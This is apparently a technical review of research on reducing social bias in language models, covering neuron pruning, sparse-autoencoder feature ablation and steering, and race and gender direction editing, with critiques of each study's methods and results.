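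Martra and colleagues attribute this to the way they choose neurons. The bias score ignores the sign of the difference, so the list includes both neurons that strengthen a stereotype and neurons that weaken it. Chance could also explain the result. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so five answers switching from one person to the other would account for the drop from 5.33 to 3.67. The paper does not report a comparison with random neurons.

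Examples of generated text show the same inconsistency. With five neurons turned off, Llama 3.2 1B generated a story in which a police officer asked to search a Black man, rather than threatening to shoot him as in the original. But with the same neurons off, its story about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood included neighbours who "started to hate them", which the original did not.

Removing 5 or 20 neurons had little effect on Llama 3.2 1B's other abilities. Across four such edits, the model kept an average of 99.49% of its original scores on five tests. The abstract gives this figure for edits of up to 40 neurons, but the researchers did not run these tests on the 40-neuron edit. The small effect is also unsurprising, because 20 neurons are a tiny fraction of the model's 131,072.

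For BERT, Voria and colleagues measured success by the drop in the model's confidence when filling in the stereotyped group. In the version listed in the table, confidence fell almost as much on the control prompts, which contained other kinds of stereotypes, so the edit was hardly selective. The difference was clearer in the other three original models, where perplexity rose by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 on the target stereotypes and 1.3 to 1.4 on the controls. But lower confidence in "young people" may just mean that the model has become more likely to name another group, and the study did not compare groups directly.

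Voria and colleagues also tested the edit on five software-engineering tasks, such as recognising rude comments by developers and filling in missing verbs in software requirements. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly for models fine-tuned on these tasks. For the model without fine-tuning, it fell by 0.46 on sentiment and 0.40 on tone. The paper describes the changes as within a few percentage points, but on the usual scale from 0 to 1 these drops would be 46 and 40 points. However, the model without fine-tuning has not learned to classify sentiment, so its scores are weak evidence of what the edit damaged.

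### Why the largest edit worked best

Lin and colleagues reduced bias the most. On a version of WinoBias in which the model picks a pronoun, Llama 3.1 chose the stereotyped pronoun 25 percentage points more often than the other one. The forward edit cut this gap to 5 points and the backward edit to 1. On BBQ, the backward edit raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 74.5% and lowered it on unambiguous ones from 91.2% to 89.0%. A simple instruction to be fair raised accuracy on ambiguous questions about as much, to 75.1%, but lowered it on unambiguous ones to 86.1%.

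However, these edits are too large to show that stereotypes are located in a few neurons. They set 10% to 40% of the final hidden state's coordinates to a constant, which is about 410 to 1,640 coordinates in Llama 3.1. Each of these coordinates then adds the same amount to a given word's score in every context.

A control with random coordinates gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1, random coordinates left the WinoBias gap at 20 to 26 points, so the choice of coordinates mattered. In Llama 3.2, they reduced the gap from 91 points to between 54 and 57, although Lin and colleagues conclude that random selection does not reduce bias at all. The attributed coordinates reduced it much further, to 19 and 3 points, but part of that improvement comes from disrupting the hidden state, whichever coordinates are chosen.

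The value of the constant matters too. The researchers tried 20 combinations of edit size and constant for each kind of bias. For gender in Llama 3.1, setting 30% of the coordinates to zero raised the StereoSet score from 77.3 to 78.1, while setting the same coordinates to −2 lowered the StereoSet score to 58.2 and the language score to 85.9. If the selected coordinates only stored the stereotype, setting them to zero should have lowered the StereoSet score.

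This search also makes the results look better than they are. Lin and colleagues split most of the test items in half, using one half to choose the settings and the other for testing. But the scores they list for the chosen settings are identical to the final results, which suggests that both come from the same items. They had too few religion items to split. Of the 20 settings for the forward edit on Llama 3.1, 15 made the religion score worse than the original 56.9, and they report the best score, 51.4, as their result.

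The paper also lacks a measure of perplexity or general knowledge, and the language score can stay steady even when a model is damaged, as happened with INLP on GPT-2. An earlier method in the comparison, which switches off feed-forward neurons, lowered Llama 3.2's gender score from 82.4 to 44.7 but also lowered its language score from 97.7 to 66.4.

### Do the results hold for other kinds of bias?

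DAMA's experiments cover only gender. Lin and colleagues tested four kinds of bias and lowered the StereoSet score for each. Each cell gives the scores for the unedited model, the forward edit and the backward edit.

| Kind of bias | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 77.3 / 68.8 / 69.8 | 82.4 / 69.6 / 67.5 | 72.4 / 68.3 / 68.3 |
| Nationality | 68.4 / 64.9 / 63.2 | 66.3 / 58.5 / 62.9 | 60.0 / 55.1 / 54.2 |
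| Profession | 77.0 / 67.9 / 71.6 | 70.9 / 61.9 / 62.2 | 69.4 / 65.8 / 59.1 |
| Religion | 56.9 / 51.4 / 49.3 | 57.9 / 52.0 / 53.3 | 60.8 / 55.4 / 54.9 |

Each kind of bias required a separate edit, with its own size and constant. For the forward edit on Llama 3.1, the best constant was 2 for gender and −2 for religion. The results do not include a model with all four edits at once, which someone who wanted a less biased model would need. On Mistral, the backward edit also lowered the language score by about 8 points for nationality and profession.

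Fairness Pruning found mostly different neurons for different kinds of bias. In the Llama models, the lists of neurons for two kinds of bias had about 20% to 32% of their combined neurons in common. Gender had the weakest signal and shared the fewest neurons with other categories. The neurons also varied by language, with only 13% to 20% overlap between English and Spanish for the same kind of bias.

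Even with different lists of neurons for each bias, switching off those listed for one bias could change the score for another. In Salamandra, switching off the five highest-ranked neurons for age moved the religion score on the ambiguous questions of EsBBQ, the Spanish version of BBQ, from −9.7 to −14.8. With 20 age neurons off, it was −7.9. Negative scores mean that the model already leaned against the stereotype, so switching off five neurons made its answers less balanced. Switching off neurons for religion also had inconsistent effects. On questions where the text gives the answer, the score went from −6.9 to −11.6 with five neurons off and to −0.5 with 40.

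## Do sparse autoencoders separate bias from knowledge about groups?

Sparse autoencoders split a hidden state into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, so researchers might be able to remove a stereotype and keep the facts. The best evidence that this can work is that switching off selected features in Gemma 2 9B made the model rely much less on gender stereotypes when interpreting pronouns, while it still recognised male and female names. But similar edits for race increased bias when the researchers reversed the order of words in the prompt. A comparison of four sets of autoencoders also found that their effects differed greatly.

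### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

A model whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates has to represent far more than 4,096 concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the usual explanation of how it does this, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model represents concepts as directions that are not quite perpendicular, so a single neuron responds to several concepts. D'Souza suspects that this is why switching off neurons in GPT-2 hardly changed its stereotypes. Switching off a neuron may have removed a small part of the stereotype along with parts of unrelated concepts.

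Gender stereotypes and facts about gender share neurons. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared stereotyped prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't" with factual ones such as "The sister is nice, isn't". For each type, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections inside the model that recovers at least 80% of its behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits for stereotyped prompts also recovered most of the behaviour on factual prompts, and vice versa. Switching off the neurons most relevant to gender bias sharply reduced the model's ability to predict factual gender. If the model were tested only on stereotyped prompts, this damage could look like an improvement.

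The two circuits must overlap somewhat, because both types of prompt end in "she" or "he" and both circuits include the components that produce these words. The stereotype and the fact could still be represented separately in units finer than neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's stored hidden states. It has an encoder and a decoder:

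z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b_dec

The encoder turns the hidden state h into a list z of feature activations, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the feature directions d, each scaled by its activation. There are more features than coordinates. Llama-Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, has 32,768 features per layer, of which 50 are active on each token. Training typically minimises

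|h − ĥ|² + λ × (penalty on active features)

so the autoencoder learns to rebuild hidden states accurately from few features. It needs no labels. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually from the texts on which it is active.

To edit feature i, one replaces its activation zᵢ with a chosen value α and decodes the result. Because ĥ is only an approximation of h, Jørgensen and Hansen first compute the error e = h − ĥ and add it back after the edit:

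h′ = ĥ(edited z) + e = h + (α − zᵢ) dᵢ

Ablation is the case α = 0, which gives h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ. Like LEACE, ablation uses one vector to measure the concept and another to subtract it, but unlike LEACE it leaves a hidden state unchanged if the feature is inactive. Without the error term, the edit would replace every hidden state with an approximation.

In a toy example of what sparse features can preserve, three concepts share two coordinates, x and y: female is (1, 0), nursing is (0.6, 0.8) and engineering is (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes the female feature as x − 0.75y, or zero if that is negative.

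| Text about | Hidden state | Female direction projected out | Female feature | After ablating the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a woman | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| nursing | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| engineering | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| a woman in nursing | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| a woman in engineering | (0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 0 | (0.4, 0.8) |

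Projection makes nursing and engineering identical, while ablation keeps them distinct. But the feature doesn't detect the woman in engineering, and ablation leaves nursing tilted towards female, so a later layer that reads the first coordinate would still favour "she" after "nurse". If a model stores a stereotype in the angle between two features, ablating one of them doesn't remove the stereotype.

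Autoencoders trained on the same hidden states can learn different features even if only their initial weights differ (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026, *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*). Larger autoencoders tend to learn more specific features.

### Anthropic's 2024 test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test on social bias, used 29 of an autoencoder's 34 million features. To steer the model, the researchers multiplied a feature's direction by a factor from −20 to 20 and added the result to the hidden states. General knowledge scores stayed about the same for all 29 features at factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

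In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus et al. (2024) prompted the model with "I asked the nurse a question, and" while increasing a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it used "she" and added that nursing is historically a female-dominated field. At 12, the completion was about women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

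Raising this feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature does not necessarily respond to texts about age. On political questions, steering a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by 3.9%. It is therefore hard to predict the effects of steering a feature from the texts that activate it.

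Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives worked best, lowering bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy. Neither feature concerns a particular group, so increasing either one is more like instructing the model to be impartial than like removing a stereotype. In a small comparison on political questions, ordinary prompts also had large effects, including on unrelated topics.

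### Toxicity features in GPT-2 and Gemma

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features related to toxicity. The researchers fed the autoencoders a sequence of profane and derogatory words and listed the ten features that were active on the most tokens. They made a second list from the features with the strongest activations. After they removed irrelevant features by hand, each list had three to eight features per layer. The list based on the number of tokens worked better.

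They compared ablation with steering, which subtracts a feature's direction:

h′ = h − s m d

Here m is the feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data, and the strength s ranges from 0.5 to 2.5. Constant steering applies this edit to every token. Conditional steering applies it only to inputs, or only to tokens, that activate the feature.

The researchers measured toxicity on the 1,199 hardest prompts of RealToxicityPrompts and had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of 250 continuations.

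| Model | Toxicity after ablation | Best toxicity with constant steering | Fluency with constant steering | Largest drop on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | lower by about 0.14 | near 0 | almost all text incoherent from strength 1.5 | about 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | lower by 0.05–0.08 | 0.11 | about the same | about 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | – | 0.12, down from 0.31 | – | – |

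At high strengths, constant steering lowered toxicity more than DPO, ProFS and three other methods. However, the researchers tried each feature separately and reported the one that reduced toxicity most, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. In GPT-2, conditional steering kept the text more fluent but reduced toxicity less.

Constant steering also doesn't use the encoder. It subtracts the same vector everywhere, as Lee and colleagues did with a toxic value vector, so we can learn little from its success about whether splitting hidden states into sparse features helps. Ablation tests that better, and it reduced toxicity less than DPO on both models.

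At a steering strength of 2.5, GPT-2's benchmark scores remained almost stable, but nearly all its text was incoherent. Goyal and colleagues take the stable scores as evidence that the model kept its knowledge. Such scores are therefore no evidence that a steered model can still write coherently. Steering can also lower scores. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that it reduced Phi-3 Mini's factual recall and reasoning scores.

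Constant steering was less effective with a larger autoencoder. Gemma's toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average with 65,000 features than with 16,000, because the larger autoencoder had divided toxicity among several narrower features. Subtracting the sum of those features reduced the difference to 0.01.

The researchers also checked whether the instruction-tuned Gemma retained its knowledge of offensive language. With token-level steering, it could still explain the history of a swear word and why slurs are harmful, though it altered some of the offensive words. This check relied on reading a few answers, but it is the right kind of test for whether an edit changes a model's output without erasing its knowledge.

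### Features that recognise a group and features that drive the answer

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether bias can be removed without damaging a model's ability to recognize groups. They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or professions and told it to label each with one of four races or one of two genders. The model should label the names correctly, but any pattern in its labels for professions reveals stereotypes, since neither "engineer" nor "janitor" implies a race.

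The researchers selected the top 100 attribution features and the top 100 correlation features in each layer. Attribution features are those that most affect the probability of the label, measured with integrated gradients. Correlation features are those whose activation rises or falls most consistently with a particular group. The researchers also tested the features on both lists, and those only on the attribution list. They ablated the chosen features by setting them to zero at the end of each name or profession.

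They measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels for a profession and a reference, averaged over 41 professions:

divergence = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)], with the sum running over all labels c

P(c) is the share of answers with label c, and R(c) is the reference share, which is an even split for race and gender. The published values fit base-2 logarithms, since one exceeds the maximum for natural logarithms. A score of 0 means an even split. If a profession always gets the same label, the score reaches its maximum, which is 1 for gender and 2 for race. A model that labelled professions at random would score near 0, but it would fail on the names.

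| Features switched off | Race: names correct | Race: bias | Gender: names correct | Gender: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| From names: attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| From names: correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| From names: on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 | 87.5% | 0.688 |
| From names: attribution only | 93.1% | 0.615 | 88.1% | 0.638 |
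| From professions: attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| From professions: correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 | 87.6% | 0.690 |
| From professions: on both lists | 94.6% | 0.911 | 87.5% | 0.693 |
| From professions: attribution only | 94.5% | 0.653 | 87.3% | 0.663 |

Switching off attribution features found on names gave the best result for race, cutting bias by 34% while lowering accuracy on names by two points. Switching off correlation features raised race bias, and switching off those found on professions also lowered accuracy on names by almost 14 points. Switching off the features that recognise a group can therefore make stereotypes worse.

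Switching off the features on both lists that were found using names almost doubled race bias to 1.784, close to the maximum. But switching off the full attribution list, which contains those features, reduced race bias, so the effects of single features are evidently not additive.

The improvement for gender is small and uneven. Each profession appeared only eight times, and most professions' scores did not change. The scores for cook, CEO and supervisor fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in the 41-profession average from 0.686 to 0.644. Race bias also changed unevenly, falling sharply for sheriffs and engineers but rising for janitors and carpenters.

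#### When the label is a level of education

In another task, the model assigned an education level to each profession, with US labour statistics as the reference. Here attribution features had the opposite effect.

| Education features switched off | Education bias | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.692 | 0.686 | 0.910 |
| Attribution | 2.969 | 0.619 | 0.821 |
| Attribution only | 2.872 | 0.614 | 0.823 |
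| Correlation | 1.172 | 0.656 | 0.937 |
| On both lists | 1.600 | 0.652 | 0.893 |

Without the attribution features, the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many professions. It had given counselors a master's degree 75% of the time and now gave them a bachelor's 86% of the time. Switching off correlation features lowered the score by 31% but made some answers less accurate. The model had always given lawyers a doctoral degree and now gave 29% of them only a bachelor's, although American lawyers normally also need a law degree. Switching off race and gender attribution features taken from the profession tasks also raised education bias, in one case to 2.927.

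In the table, attribution features found on the education task reduced gender bias by 10%, more than the 6% from those found on gendered names. The study has no control with random features, so part of these reductions may come from disrupting the task in general.

The features with the highest attribution respond to dates, numbers, technical terms and programming code. Shan and Mueller interpret them as signs of formal language that the model associates with competence and hence with certain groups. A simpler explanation is that the model needs them to write a list in a fixed format. Ablating attribution features raised the perplexity of these lists by 30% on average, and by 70% for lists from the gender–profession task.

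#### Does the separation hold in other tests?

When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every race ablation raised race bias and made the model less accurate on names. Gender bias still fell, but accuracy on names usually fell too.

The results were better on Winogender, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to in ordinary sentences. Switching off attribution features from the gender–profession task raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6% on the harder sentences, which contradict a stereotype. On the remaining sentences with "he" or "she", the published figures imply a drop from 87% to 85%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 5, mostly because the model got better at the harder sentences. DAMA, by contrast, had narrowed a similar gap in two LLaMA models by making them worse at the easier ones. All four ways of choosing features raised accuracy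 on the harder sentences to between 78% and 80%, so the test doesn't support one selection method over another.

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and the recognition of groups rely on independent mechanisms, at least for gender. But names may be an unusually easy control, because in Veloso and Schütze's study, circuits for gendered names recovered less of the model's behaviour on other gender tasks than any other circuits did. A stricter test would check whether the edited Gemma still continues a sentence about a sister with "she".

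Recognizing a group and stereotyping it were harder to separate in a medical setting. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a feature in Gemma 2 models that responds to "African American" but also to "incarceration". Using this feature to make a model write about Black patients could also introduce such associations into the text. They report mixed results for reducing bias with SAE features, which they consider more promising for detecting when a model relies on race.

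### One feature at a time in several languages

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond differently to two possible answers to the same question. For example, if the question is whether a grandfather or a grandson struggles to book a cab by phone, "grandfather" is the stereotyped answer. They then switched off these features one at a time and measured how each change affected bias in English, Spanish and Dutch on SHADES, a separate multilingual set of stereotypes.

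Most of the features seem to represent groups rather than stereotypes. Of 139 Llama-Scope features with a published description, 123 matched the social category the researchers had used to find them, with topics such as old age, pronouns and family roles. The selection method makes this likely because the two answers name different people. A feature for old age will respond to "grandfather" whether or not it also represents a stereotype about old people and phones.

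| Autoencoders | Active features per token | Average change in bias | Significant reductions | Similar effect across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope, English | 50 | −0.0553 | 9.6% | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope, English | about 158 | −0.0156 | 3.1% | 6% |
| Llama-Multi, multilingual | about 10,827 | +0.0002 | 1.8% | 7% |
| Qwen-Multi, multilingual | about 26,893 | −0.0008 | 4.3% | 6% |

Only Llama-Scope reduced bias clearly more often than expected by chance. If no ablation had any effect, about 2.5% would still count as significant reductions at the usual 5% threshold. Ablations could also increase bias: for disability, ablating Llama-Scope features moved the score towards the stereotype by 0.280 on average, while ablating Gemma-Scope features moved it away by 0.090.

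Llama-Scope and Llama-Multi are sets of autoencoders for the same model, so their different results must come from the autoencoders. Tumurchuluun and colleagues point out that the sets differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the number of active features is a plausible one. About a third of Llama-Multi's 32,768 features are active on every token, as are about four fifths of Qwen-Multi's, so these autoencoders are hardly sparse, and removing one feature removes very little of the representation.

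Reconstruction error may also account for some of the change. The paper's formula for ablation decodes the edited features without adding the error back. If the researchers compared the result with the untouched model, the measured change includes the effect of replacing the hidden state with an approximation. That effect would probably be largest for Llama-Scope, which rebuilds each hidden state from only 50 features. Running the autoencoder with no feature switched off would show how much of the change comes from reconstruction alone.

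The researchers counted a feature as acting alike across languages if its effects varied by less than half their average size. Between 6% and 18% of features met this criterion, but none met the corresponding one for social categories. The result for social categories fits the finding from Fairness Pruning that different kinds of bias mostly involve different neurons. Features that act alike across languages are not necessarily better targets. They had larger effects in Llama-Scope but not in the two multilingual sets, and in Gemma-Scope they had smaller effects for English and Spanish.

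### Do simpler directions work better?

An autoencoder can miss information that a model uses. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) steered a model's hidden states and showed that information about race affected its credit decisions. The researchers then looked for autoencoder features that varied with the applicant's race after accounting for income, credit score and other financial details, but found none that clearly represented race. Either the information was spread over many features, or autoencoders with 16,000 features were too small to isolate it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found race and ethnicity spread over many units, and biased behaviour persisted after the researchers reversed the sign of the most active neurons.

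AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether steering can make a model write about a chosen concept, such as baseball, while still following instructions. In its tests, simple baselines, including differences of group means, beat sparse autoencoders, and a plain prompt worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of this. They used tagged posts from Stack Exchange to choose and label the features of Gemma 2 9B's autoencoders, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. With these changes, steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, though not to prompting.

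This improves the case for autoencoders, but AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept, not whether it can remove a stereotype and leave the facts in place. The improved method also needs labelled text to choose the features, so it loses the autoencoder's advantage of working without labels. The same labels could be used to compute a difference of means, which is simpler.

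## Does removing race and gender directions make decisions about people fairer?

Removing race and gender directions can make decisions fairer, although the evidence comes mostly from hiring tests on a handful of open models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) edited one race direction and one gender direction at every layer, which reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to less than 2.5. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) edited a much larger race subspace in two small models. This lowered bias in three of four tests but often failed when the prompt changed.

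### Two small models and invented applicants

Nguyen and Tan asked Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct for yes-or-no decisions about invented people. Each admissions profile gives the applicant's name, grades, numbers of clubs and recommendation letters, and one of 20 American universities. The hiring profiles cover 40 jobs and give years of experience, degree and referrals. The profiles never state a race, but names such as "Lakesha" or "Connor" suggest one.

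The model judges each profile four times, once each with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions, so the name changed the decision for roughly 27% to 31% of profiles. Some of those changes may not be due to race, because two names from the same group could also lead to different decisions.

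Gemma admitted 62.0% of applicants with White names and 49.8% of those with Black names. LLaMA offered jobs to 83.0% of Asian applicants and 50.0% of White ones. The researchers looked for prompts on which the decisions differed by race, so these figures do not measure how biased the models are in general.

They first tried adding a sentence about fairness to the prompt. Each cell gives the bias score, then the average acceptance rate.

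| Added instruction | Gemma, admissions | Gemma, hiring | LLaMA, admissions | LLaMA, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 / 55.4% | 8.6 / 64.4% | 14.2 / 52.3% | 26.8 / 69.4% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 / 30.2% | 20.3 / 44.1% | 0.9 / 99.4% | 1.8 / 99.0% |
| The same, adding that it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 / 42.0% | 20.6 / 28.4% | 0.1 / 99.9% | 1.3 / 99.1% |
| It is very important that demographics have no influence | 5.5 / 3.8% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 100% | 0.6 / 99.6% |
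| We do not support affirmative action | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 16.5 / 80.3% | 0.7 / 99.8% |

No instruction lowered the bias score while keeping the acceptance rate near its original level. Two instructions more than doubled Gemma's bias in hiring. The scores near zero come from models that rejected or accepted almost everyone, which treats groups equally but makes the decisions useless.

### Distributed alignment search

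Before editing the models, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find where the models represent race. This method looks for a subspace by swapping its contents between a model's representations of two applicants.

1. Take a target applicant and a source applicant with different names and qualifications.
2. Ask the model about the target's qualifications with the source's name. This is the answer that the swap should reproduce.
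3. Run the model on both original profiles. At one layer and one token, replace the part of the target's hidden state that lies in a candidate subspace with the source's part:

   h′ = (I − P) h(target) + P h(source)

4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent so that the answers after the swap match those from step 2 as often as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The researchers tried two edits to the part of each applicant's representation that lies in the subspace, which is given by the orthogonal projection P. Averaging replaces this part with its average over many applicants, and projection sets it to zero.

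A toy example shows the difference. Suppose the hidden state has one coordinate for qualifications and one for race, and the model accepts an applicant if the two add up to more than 4. The race coordinate is 4.4 for favoured names and 3.6 for the others.

| Applicant | Unedited | Race parts swapped | Race part averaged | Race part set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, with a disfavoured name: (0.2, 3.6) | 3.8, reject | 4.6, accept | 4.2, accept | 0.2, reject |
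| Weaker, with a favoured name: (−0.2, 4.4) | 4.2, accept | 3.4, reject | 3.8, reject | −0.2, reject |

Averaging lets the qualifications decide. Setting the coordinate to zero rejects everyone, because the rest of the model expects a value near 4.

The search worked best on the last token of the prompt. In Gemma, swapping the subspace had the same effect as changing the name in 85% of admissions cases (at layer 10) and 84% of hiring cases (at layer 12), compared with about 50% by chance. LLaMA reached at most 74%.

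The subspaces had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072, whereas LEACE never needs more than three directions to equalise the averages of four groups. Most of what the edit replaces is therefore probably not race. The subspaces are also trained to capture whatever the name contributes to the decision, rather than race specifically, and this could include the applicant's apparent gender.

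### Averaging lowered bias, but sometimes reversed it

The table gives the bias score and the acceptance rate for each group, in percent.

| Model, task and edit | Bias score | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions, unedited | 13.54 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| averaged | 5.75 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| projected out | 2.60 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
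| Gemma, hiring, unedited | 8.55 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| averaged | 5.31 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| projected out | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA, admissions, unedited | 14.20 | 56.0 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| averaged | 9.58 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA, hiring, unedited | 26.79 | 83.0 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 50.0 |
| averaged | 37.84 | 19.8 | 68.8 | 54.5 | 84.5 |

Averaging cut Gemma's bias score by 57% on admissions and 38% on hiring, and LLaMA's by 32% on admissions. In LLaMA's hiring decisions, it increased the bias, turning a preference for Asian applicants into a stronger preference for White applicants. The ranking of the groups also reversed in LLaMA's admissions decisions and, to a lesser extent, in Gemma's.

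Averaging gives every applicant the same content in the subspace, so a reversal must come from somewhere else. Either the rest of the hidden state also carries information about the name, or later layers retrieve the name again from earlier tokens. One of the control experiments supports the second explanation. Replacing Gemma's entire hidden state at that layer and token with an average hardly changed the bias score on admissions (11.94) or the acceptance rates. Later attention heads must have retrieved both the name and the qualifications again from earlier tokens.

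Projection gave the best result on Gemma's admissions task, but it made Gemma reject every job applicant in the hiring task. Projecting out a random 500-dimensional subspace made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks. Evidently, removing a quarter of a hidden state's dimensions can break the model regardless of what they represent.

### What happened when the prompt changed

Nguyen and Tan then tested whether the subspace from the admissions task also worked on other tasks. On hiring, averaging lowered Gemma's bias score from 7.28 to 2.67 and left all four acceptance rates between 69% and 71%. But projecting out a random subspace at the same layer (layer 11) lowered the score to 3.95 and left the rates just as close together, so the result is not clear evidence that the admissions subspace transferred.

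The edit failed when the same facts appeared in a bulleted list instead of a sentence, and Gemma's average acceptance rate fell from 40.9% to 3.8%. The reverse transfer, from lists to sentences, worked better. It lowered the bias score from 10.94 to 6.44 and left the acceptance rate about the same.

In a third test, the prompt stated the applicant's race. Gemma admitted only 18.8% of White applicants and between 57% and 71% of the other groups, the reverse of its bias when only the name suggested race. Averaging within the subspace lowered the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole hidden state lowered it almost as much, to 5.05. Using the admissions subspace made LLaMA hire everyone.

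### Company details bring out bias in larger models

Larger models follow fairness instructions better, at least in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real information technology résumés and changed only the name and pronouns. They tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates, averaged over the four instructions, were about 2 percentage points or less.

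The gaps grew when the researchers made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose to between 6 and 9 points. The largest average gap was 12 points, and the gap reached 15 points for single combinations of model, context and instruction. All significant gaps favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

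Passages about diversity in Meta's text might have explained the direction of the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted them. Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but it came back when the researchers added a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

Acceptance rates may explain part of the effect. In the simple setting, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so few decisions were close enough for a name to change them. In the realistic setting, they accepted between 40% and 83%, so the same underlying bias may have changed more decisions.

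### One race direction and one gender direction at every layer

Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from a different dataset, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. It contains short synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. The edit has four steps at each layer.

1. Average the hidden states over all tokens of the texts about each group, for example White and Black applicants. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
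2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ, and scale the result to length 1:

   u = (r₊ − r₋) / σ, scaled to length 1

3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction.

4. While the model runs, use affine editing to move the hidden state of every token to the midpoint along both the race and the gender direction.

The edit needs only one label per text, so nobody has to decide whether each token is male or female. It also doesn't depend on which group the model favours, because it moves both groups to the same midpoint.

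The scaling in step 2 keeps coordinates with very large values from dominating the direction. Suppose the groups differ by 10 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100, and by 1 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 2. The unscaled direction points almost entirely along the first coordinate, although the second separates the groups much better. After scaling, the differences are 0.1 and 0.5, so the direction points mostly along the second.

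As the paper writes the formula, however, the edit subtracts along u, which after scaling is no longer parallel to the difference between the group averages. In the example, the averages would still differ by 9.4 on the first coordinate after the edit, so by the LEACE theorem a linear classifier could still tell the groups apart. The edit can still make the model's decisions fairer if they depend on the part that the edit neutralises.

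### How well the edit worked

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to always less than 2.5 points and usually less than 1, both with Meta's description and with General Motors' description plus the top-10% rule. The models still received the instructions against bias, so these results reflect the combined effect of the edit and the instructions.

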